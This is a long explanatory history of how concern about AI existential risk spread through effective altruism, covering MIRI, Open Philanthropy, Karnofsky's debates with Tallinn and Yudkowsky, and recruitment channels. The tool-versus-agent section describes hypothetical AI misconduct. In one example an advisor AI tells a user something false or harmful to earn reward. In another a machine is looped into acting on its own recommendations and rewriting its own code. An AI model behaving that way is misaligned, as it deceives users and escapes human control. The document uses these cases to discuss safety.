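# How concern about AI risk spread through effective altruism, and how MIRI and other AI safety groups came apart

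## Which groups are involved, and what do they share?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. During the 2010s, preventing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from destroying humanity became one of its main causes. The concern is older than the movement, and took shape in the early 2000s in a small circle around what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It later spread to donors, charities, university departments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many of the people it reached came to disagree with MIRI, and with one another, about how to respond to the danger.

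### Terms

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Writers on the subject mostly mean superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task. They worry about alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Early texts call this the "Friendly AI problem", and later ones the "value alignment problem". Few of these writers expect a superintelligence to hate anyone. In the standard illustration, the paperclip maximizer, someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because its makers left everything else they cared about out of its goal. The *Timeline of AI safety* traces this example to a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

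People in the field disagree about how long humanity has to solve the problem. Their "timelines" are their forecasts of when AI will reach some stated, very high level, and these vary even within one organization. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how far away artificial general intelligence was, meaning roughly AI that can match people in every area. The median answer was nine years and the longest was 52.

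The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* defines effective altruism as the use of evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of helping others. The movement's early reasoning relied on arithmetic. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders, calculated that a charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so he could pay for some 42,000 cures by living on a student's budget throughout his academic career. Effective altruists also compare whole problems to decide which deserve the most money and effort, a practice they call cause prioritization. They give priority to problems that are important, that few others work on, and on which extra work would make progress. AI safety is now one of the movement's main causes, along with global health, animal welfare and protection against pandemics.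 Few people can check an argument about machines that do not yet exist, so much depends on deference, which means adopting a view because trusted people hold it.

The rationalist community is made up of people who study how to reason well and who gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. It has been linked to AI since it began. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was making less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He hoped that a lasting culture of clear thinking would supply new researchers. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, but many people belong to only one group.

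Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive today, so on this view even a small cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh a large benefit to the living. The Centre for Effective Altruism stresses that many people in the movement reject longtermism, and a person can fear AI without it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* described longtermism as a concern with "unlikely but existential threats". But in 2015 MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* had argued that an AI catastrophe is highly probable if nobody works to avert it, and that nobody should give to MIRI "just in case". Someone who accepts that probability and expects AI that dangerous within decades has enough reason to be alarmed for people already alive.

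### The organisations

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, as the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records, and took its present name in 2013. Its best-known research programme, agent foundations, is a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment.

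LessWrong began in February 2009 (early March according to the EA Forum), with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias as its first material. By 2016 it was nearly inactive. Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017 and added the AI Alignment Forum, a section for research discussion, in 2018. His team, named Lightcone Infrastructure since 2021, also runs Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that hosts conferences and training programmes. In Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka wrote that most public thinking about AI existential risk before 2022 took place on these two sites. The claim is hard to measure, and he made it in a fundraising appeal. Still, both camps used the same forum. The two most upvoted posts he listed are Yudkowsky's catalogue of reasons to expect catastrophe and a reply by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of it.

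Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists there worked on existential risk, and Ord and Bostrom both wrote influential books while attached to it. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

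GiveWell began with an informal group of colleagues in finance who wanted to know where their donations would do the most good but found little data. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007 to collect that data and evaluate charities. Its recommendations have focused on global health, such as mosquito nets to prevent malaria. GiveWell matters to the history of AI risk mainly because of its offshoot, Open Philanthropy.

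The Centre for Effective Altruism began in Oxford in 2011, when Ord and another philosopher, William MacAskill, needed a legal umbrella for two projects. One was Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. The other was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice service that MacAskill and Ben Todd had started that February. Seventeen people voted on the umbrella's name, and "effective altruism" spread from there to the whole movement. The Centre runs conferences and supports local groups. It has no authority over anyone else who uses the label and keeps no register of affiliated organisations.

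Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership that GiveWell formed in 2011 with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, became independent of GiveWell in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It is the largest funder linked to effective altruism, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures. AI has been one of its focus areas since 2016, after Karnofsky, once a public critic of MIRI, changed his mind about the subject. Its grants include $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. It had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

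The large AI companies employ safety researchers. The three usually mentioned are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Dario and Daniela Amodei left it with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. The companies' safety staff mostly do machine-learning alignment, which is alignment research on the kind of neural networks now in use. Effective altruism has influenced many of these researchers, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes, but the companies are not effective altruist organisations.

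Universities and small nonprofits make up the rest of the field. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Christiano left OpenAI around the start of 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, expanded the same year.

### Common ground and lines of division

Nearly everyone in these organisations who works on AI believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that too few people work on preventing it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's leaders think those companies are heading for disaster, but they welcomed the statement as a sign that opinion was moving.

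The signatories agreed that AI could kill everyone. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points out that many effective altruists, including some who work in AI safety, do not believe that it will. Outside these circles, people also dispute whether AI risk should be a priority. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence while people are starving.

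Those who accept the danger disagree about how hard alignment is. MIRI thinks present knowledge is far from sufficient, while others think sustained research has a fair chance of success. They also disagree about which research helps, with some favouring mathematical theory about ideal reasoners and others favouring experiments on existing neural networks. Their public approaches differ too. MIRI openly calls for an international halt, while others prefer to speak more cautiously and to work inside AI companies or on standards and regulation.

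The labels "MIRI-aligned" and "the others" are both loose. "MIRI-aligned" here means MIRI and those who share its view that alignment is very hard and that the building of superintelligence should stop. Even MIRI's own staff disagreed about strategy. When the institute announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, added a dissent to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the longer run and wanted more staff for experimental work. The same document describes MIRI as "fans of Redwood", and MIRI had helped to set up office space for Redwood and other groups. "The others" is even vaguer, since it groups a safety engineer at OpenAI, a professor at Berkeley and a grant officer in San Francisco together because none of them shares MIRI's view.

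People also move between these organisations. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015 and then joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky went from GiveWell to Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Such moves make it hard to attribute a person's opinions to one organisation.

Some of those involved dispute how they or the movement are described. eNCA calls Dario Amodei a key figure in the early days of effective altruism but says he now distances himself from it. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that neither he nor his sister has ever identified as an effective altruist. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and noted that global health has for years received much more money. During the public quarrel of 2026,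 critics made opposite charges against the movement within a few weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, placed groups with ties to it in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants to hold AI back, while Williams (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that it had grown too close to the AI companies. Both could point to real examples, because some people in the movement want AI development to stop and others are paid to advance it.

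### Main events

- **July 2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI.
- **2005:** Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2007:** Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell.
- **February 2009:** LessWrong opens.
- **2011:** 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism start in Oxford.
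- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2024:** MIRI announces that policy and public communication will probably take priority over research.
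- **April 2024:** The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- **2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.

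## How did AI risk reach effective altruism?

Concern about AI risk spread mostly between people who knew each other. Between 2000 and 2016 it passed from Yudkowsky's circle at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) to philosophers in Oxford and donors who followed GiveWell. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky eventually came to share it, and he would soon direct far more money than any of them. He had doubted it for years and published his reasons at the time, so readers can compare them with his later account of why he changed his mind.

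### The case for putting AI first

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky contributed the claim that people must give a very powerful machine acceptable aims before it becomes too capable to correct. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explained that the institute expected this to go wrong because human values are complex and "it is difficult to specify what we want". Yudkowsky had been making the same point for years on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, among a much larger number of posts about how to reason well. Many readers came for the posts on reasoning and became worried about AI as well.

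Bostrom supplied a reason to rank such a danger above every other cause. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Bostrom counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from each. Simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer. The supercluster could therefore support roughly 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each second of delay in settling it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Counting only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

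Bostrom concludes from this that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should simply aim to minimise existential risk, though it might seem that they should hurry technology along. Any delay that people can realistically affect is a matter of years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years, and an extinct humanity would never settle them. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

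The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that each counts even when there are very many of them, and that their distance in time does not make them matter much less. Bostrom also considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. On their view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people, a loss he places in the same range as world poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. The stakes rise again if some people now alive have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy the settled universe, but then speed matters as well as safety. Effective altruists later adopted the essay's title as a catchphrase. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they usually use it to mean the value lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost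 through delay.

Bostrom's essay did not argue that AI was the greatest of these dangers. Other people combined the two arguments, and some were already thinking about donations. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, the stock market speculator Peter (2007) took the essay as showing that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction.

By then Bostrom had the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The businessman James Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for the institute, according to *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. Toby Ord, who started Giving What We Can in 2009, also worked there. People on LessWrong rarely discussed giving until mid-2010, when one article urged readers to give generously and effectively, and a contest for the best essay on efficient charity followed. So the movement's founders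 and the people worried about AI were reading and employing one another before the movement was called "effective altruism".

### GiveWell's donors start asking

Karnofsky first encountered the idea in 2007, the year GiveWell began. Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle, pointed him to Bostrom's essay and told him that AI was the area where he should apply its argument. He described his reaction nine years later in an Open Philanthropy memo, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views, and he took this as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state. When he showed friends essays like Bostrom's, they found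 that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

GiveWell's followers kept bringing up AI risk. In a short June 2010 post, *Singularity Summit*, Karnofsky wrote that several people had asked him whether to donate to the institute. He replied that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the topic, but that the institute was still not a strong place to give.

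The comments under this post contain an early version of a dispute that ran for years. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then for Karnofsky, defended acting on small chances. He compared it to voting in a presidential election, which can be reasonable even though a voter in some American swing states has only about a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive. A one in ten million chance of achieving that is equivalent to cutting the risk by one in a billion, which he thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and very few work on preventing extinction.

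Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities if he trusted them. He would pay, for example, to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths. But here he felt he had no figure, only a vague story with enormous stakes. People on LessWrong call this problem "Pascal's Mugging". A stranger promises an unimaginably large reward in return for your wallet, and you cannot honestly set the probability low enough to give refusing the higher expected value. Karnofsky thought that anyone whose reasoning recommends handing over the wallet should distrust that reasoning.

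### The debate with Tallinn

In 2011 Karnofsky began to look at the institute more seriously, partly because GiveWell was about to consider giving opportunities beyond proven charities. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records a phone call on 10 May and six weeks of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the institute and put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, who does not ask whether the search for a cure has commercial uses. Karnofsky said the institute's research was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who would co-found Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call and was sceptical. He suspected that the institute's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to whatever people eventually built.

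Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades, and Karnofsky said this did not sound unreasonable. But they disagreed about what kind of machine it would be. Karnofsky pictured something like Google Maps and sketched the code. The program would work out what the user wants, predict and score the outcome of each possible action, and report the best one. It would then stop, and a person would decide what to do next.

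Tallinn replied that such a machine would be unstable, because it takes almost no work to add a loop that carries out whatever the machine recommends. His example was a small "master" program that repeatedly queries the machine for the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He added that rival teams would be under pressure to cut out the slow human in the middle and to let the machine improve its own code. Karnofsky granted that the machine would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he still could not see what the institute's work would add, because an unscrupulous owner would ignore research on friendliness and a careful one would not need it.

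Near the end, Tallinn tried to summarize what Karnofsky had to believe, which was that there was at least a 99% chance that the first such AI would be of the Google Maps kind, would have no side effects, and would never help anyone build a different kind. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but was close enough for the moment. He thought their remaining disagreement came from different intuitions about how people would behave and how to act under uncertainty. Tallinn thought their different odds on the Google Maps machine were enough to explain why they valued the institute differently.

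### The 2012 critique

The following year, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted it only on LessWrong because he assumed everyone interested would see it there.

The best-known part of Karnofsky's critique distinguishes "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user the result and how it got there, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought the program had no goal that it could advance by misleading the driver. He believed nearly all existing software worked this way or could easily do so, and that advanced AI probably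 would too. If so, people could use a very capable tool to study the safety of agents, and their work would soon surpass any theory the institute could devise beforehand. He complained that the institute simply assumed AI would be an agent.

In his other objections, Karnofsky accepted the institute's assumptions and still criticized its plan. Even if it designed an agent with "Friendly" aims and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and by the institute's own account a small error would be fatal. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly aims would turn out to be irrelevant, since narrower AI tools might change the world beyond recognition before the problem arose.

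Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument as Pascal's Mugging, and added that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too.

The rest of the critique is about the organisation. The institute lacked impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational without achievements to support that belief. He wanted them to test themselves on something outsiders could judge, such as a commercially useful invention. He also mentioned a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, though he still considered reducing extinction risks a promising field for philanthropy.

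### The replies

Yudkowsky answered the part about tools, and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, answered nearly everything else. Yudkowsky's main point was that somebody has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics. Suppose a programmer rewards a machine for giving advice that the user understands and proves accurate. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. If the programmer rewards good outcomes instead, the machine may earn the most reward by telling the user something false. A person also can't always check the advice. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations.

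Yudkowsky also denied that most software needs a person's permission before it acts. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. He answered the charge that the institute had neglected an obvious solution by naming several AI pioneers and science fiction writers who had not found it obvious. He argued that judging whether a tool is safer than an agent takes the same expertise as designing a safe agent, so the world needed specialists in the subject either way.

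Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of the critique, agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its management had been poor. He said it had few endorsements partly because it had not tried hard to get them. He noted that even if the first six teams were careful and built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He denied that the institute's case depended on AI improving itself overnight. He also wrote that the case did not rest on a tiny chance of a large impact, since the institute argued that the chance was not tiny.

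Karnofsky thanked them both but was not persuaded. Several of his criticisms lost force if the institute was open to any approach that might reduce AI risk, but donors would then have less to judge it by and would need more confidence in its team. He had not yet seen evidence that justified such confidence. On tools, Karnofsky predicted that people would build AI whose reasoning a person could inspect, and Yudkowsky predicted that no simple design would be as safe as it sounded, but neither could settle the question by argument in 2012.

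### What changed by 2015

The two sides kept talking. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked who at MIRI was doing what. In *conversation on existential risk* (2014), Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky discussed Karnofsky's wider views, which Yudkowsky knew mainly from the Effective Altruism Summit. Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophes in general and did not sharply separate extinction from other catastrophes.

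He had moved to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. He had expected to hear the missing counterarguments, but he came away thinking that most AI researchers had no interest in the subject or feared looking unserious, and that many had no concrete reason for dismissing it. In January 2014 his team began a short investigation. By June he guessed that researchers were neglecting a real problem.

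Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought it made much the same case as MIRI in clearer and more careful language. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it, but it got wide and often favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and a leading figure in AI research, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher making the argument he had made about tools.

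Interest among well-known scientists was growing before the book came out. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) reports that Tallinn founded a centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. In April 2014 Russell published a warning with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with Tegmark among its founders, followed in May.

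In January 2015 this institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the conference a landmark event. It produced an open letter, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Reports from the conference mattered more to Karnofsky than the letter, which he thought was worded too broadly to be an endorsement of Bostrom. Since 2007 he had assumed that strong hidden counterarguments existed, and the reports convinced him that they did not. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

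Technical progress also weakened his argument about tools. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was producing systems whose reasoning people could not easily read. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward, so this method may produce an agent more easily than a tool. Karnofsky had known both developments were possible but thought them unlikely.

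Karnofsky still wondered whether the field needed him, now that it had attracted so much attention and money. To find out, Open Philanthropy followed the Future of Life Institute's first grant competition, which Musk had funded and which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that there were more good proposals than the available money could fund, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Amodei, who had been sceptical in 2011, helped review the first round as Open Philanthropy's technical adviser. That year Karnofsky also came to expect very powerful AI much sooner than before, and in 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

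### Argument, experts or friends?

In his memo, Karnofsky ranks the change in how he explained the experts' silence first among these influences, ahead of deep learning, improvements at MIRI and a better opinion of effective altruism. He says his social circle was also a factor, "though a relatively minor one".

The argument itself cannot explain the timing, since by his own description Bostrom's book repeated what MIRI had been saying without much success. Deep learning is the exception, because it was directly relevant to whether a tool was feasible and would have been a reason to reconsider no matter who had pointed it out.

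Expert reaction is a better-supported explanation, because Karnofsky had said beforehand that it could change his mind. In May 2011 he told Tallinn he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better". By 2015 he had less than that. Russell agreed that the problem was real, other researchers were polite or silent, and no decisive objection had appeared. This removed a reason to disbelieve the claim but gave little reason to believe it. Experts may also have kept quiet because they found the arguments too vague to refute. In 2012 Karnofsky himself had said the institute's arguments were too vague for a tight rebuttal.

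The influence of friendship is the hardest to weigh, partly because his contacts influenced him in both directions. He had known Vassar and Shulman for years without being persuaded, and in 2011 technically minded friends outside their circle had encouraged his faith in tools. After 2013 he shared a house with Beckstead, and some of what he heard about AI researchers came through friends in the field. The disclosures attached to the 2015 grant show how close the circle had become. Muehlhauser now worked for GiveWell. MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, lived with two GiveWell analysts, and MIRI had two proposals in the competition. Beckstead, who took part in the decisions, was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had also applied. He was also a friend and former colleague of the man who helped run the competition.

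None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and Open Philanthropy published the list itself. But one item in the memo suggests that trust influenced Karnofsky more than the memo's ranking implies. Among the things he learned from 2013 to 2015, he lists that key staff at MIRI and Bostrom's institute did not rest their case on tiny probabilities. Yet Tallinn had given him a double-digit estimate in 2011, and his own critique had noted that the institute's leaders rejected the tiny-probability argument. Most of the information was old, but he had come to think better of the people who gave it to him. The memo partly acknowledges this, saying that as his opinion of effective altruists rose, he became readier to believe that they had thought their arguments through. His view of AI had in turn raised his opinion of them, so the two changes reinforced each other and no ranking can fully separate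 them.

The posts and emails from 2010 to 2014 confirm what Karnofsky believed and when, a record that most conversion stories lack. They don't show what he would have concluded if he had stayed in New York and read the same book. He considered whether stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status company had slowed him down, and wrote that he knew of no good way to tell. It is just as hard to tell what sped him up. His account is therefore more reliable on the order of events than on how much each cause mattered, and one man's case is weak evidence of how others came to agree.

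Karnofsky's views mattered because he helped lead Open Philanthropy, which deliberately gave great weight to its leaders' personal judgement. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described his change of mind as a major factor in its decision to fund work on AI risk and effective altruism. Open Philanthropy still had considerable doubts about MIRI's research, which it reviewed that same year.

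## Through which channels does the concern spread?

Karnofsky came to fear AI through years of argument with the people who first warned about it, but few others did. A more typical newcomer is about 20 and at university. They read something about AI, find other people who take the danger seriously, join a reading course, go to a conference, ask for career advice and apply for a fellowship, grant or job. Many skip steps or take them in a different order, and an unknown number lose interest along the way.

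### From a first encounter to a salary

Reading is often the first step. Some people start with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, others with the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on reasoning. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction serial in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. Some of its readers went on to LessWrong and found the arguments about AI there. The blog Wait But Why explained superintelligence to a general audience, drawing on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Some people arrive through the philosopher Peter Singer, though his best-known writing is about poverty and animals. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) note in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that Singer has reservations about putting extinction risk ahead of poverty.

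Student groups give their members company. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students ate pizza and talked about their career plans. Students run these clubs, many with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Many groups also offer a reading course. The best known is AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), in which a small group discusses set texts on AI risk each week. Organisers at Oxford put this course before any research project, partly to filter participants. Machine-learning students are so keen to get research experience that the organisers feared they would otherwise attract people who mainly wanted to make AI more capable.

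*Field Building Analysis*, a second-hand summary, reports that 37% of the 2022 participants in courses run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact now work full-time on AI safety. But people who apply for such a course are already leaning towards the work, and the figure does not show how many would have gone into it anyway.

At conferences, newcomers meet people who already work in the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the main series, EA Global, and supports smaller local events called EAGx. Career advice comes mostly from 80,000 Hours, which offers articles, a podcast, a job board and individual advice, and looks for candidates on behalf of employers. Its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave it more than $20 million up to 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*. Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried have also donated to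 it.

Training programmes take people who have decided to try the work. ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for machine-learning research, and MATS pairs its fellows with established researchers. Earlier, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran workshops for computer scientists and a summer fellowship. *Field Building Analysis* puts the cost of one career change at $5,000 to $40,000, with ARENA near the bottom and MATS near the top. These estimates have the same weakness as BlueDot's 37%, because they count some people who would have changed careers without help.

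A grant or a job matters most to people who find the argument plausible but cannot afford to act on it. Taillandier and her colleagues drew on more than 40 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. A computer science professor told them that he might spend more time on AI safety "if I were a better person", but that he would then lose the funding that supported his students. A graduate student had at first rejected the arguments because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people.

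Some people who reach the end of this route go on to recruit others. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, compares the reasoning to a pyramid scheme. Someone who recruits two people like themselves seems to do more good than by working alone, but if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do the research.

### What people say influenced them

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports a detailed attempt to find out which of these channels matter. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people whose careers it expected to do an unusual amount of good. Most of them worked on longtermist causes, such as AI, or were interested in them.

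Survey respondents first named, without prompting, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places. A rating of "slightly helped" scored 1 point, "helped" scored 3, and "helped a lot" scored 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. The table shows how respondents divided the credit, and its right-hand column uses only the unprompted answers.

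| Kind of influence | Share among the 34 listed items | Share when individuals count too |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Conversations with specific people | not included | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other works | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

Seven influences did well on most measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and student groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. Rose did not rank them against one another. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong matched them or came close behind, depending on the measure. Much of OpenAI's score came from employees who rated their own employer highly. Respondents had more complaints about rationalist organisations and writings than about the other influences, even though some of the rationalist ones had helped a great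 many people.

In the survey, the highest-scoring item got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than a tenth of the total. Open Philanthropy had previously thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than a hundred times as influential as the others. Credit for groups was more concentrated, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 40–55% of it. The median respondent had first heard of these ideas at 20, and on average respondents thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them.

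People are poor judges of what changed them, and the survey results depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when a question listed it as an option, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of influences unaided. The people who ran the survey were major funders of the field and could see who gave each answer. About 62% of the unprompted answers, such as a supportive family or an open mind, were too general or too personal to fit the table. Rose mainly cautions that nearly all the respondents were success stories, so the survey provides little evidence about what drove other people away.

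Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveys the wider movement, and its 2020 survey had about ten times as many respondents. In one of the movement's earliest surveys, people had most often first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, friends or Giving What We Can. By the *EA Survey 2019*, LessWrong had clearly declined, while 80,000 Hours accounted for 17% of newcomers in both 2018 and 2019. In the *EA Survey 2020*, podcasts had nearly caught up, at 15.2% of that year's newcomers, and more than half of those who came through podcasts named the host Sam Harris. In the *EA Survey 2022*, respondents could choose several factors that had been important for getting involved, and 58% chose 80,000 Hours, 44% personal contact and 36.8% groups.

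These surveys measure entry into effective altruism, not belief in AI risk. They do show which organisation newcomers were most likely to encounter, and that organisation changed what it offered in 2025.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to cover many others. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three main reasons. The staff thought it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also believed people could still influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to bring more people into the work.

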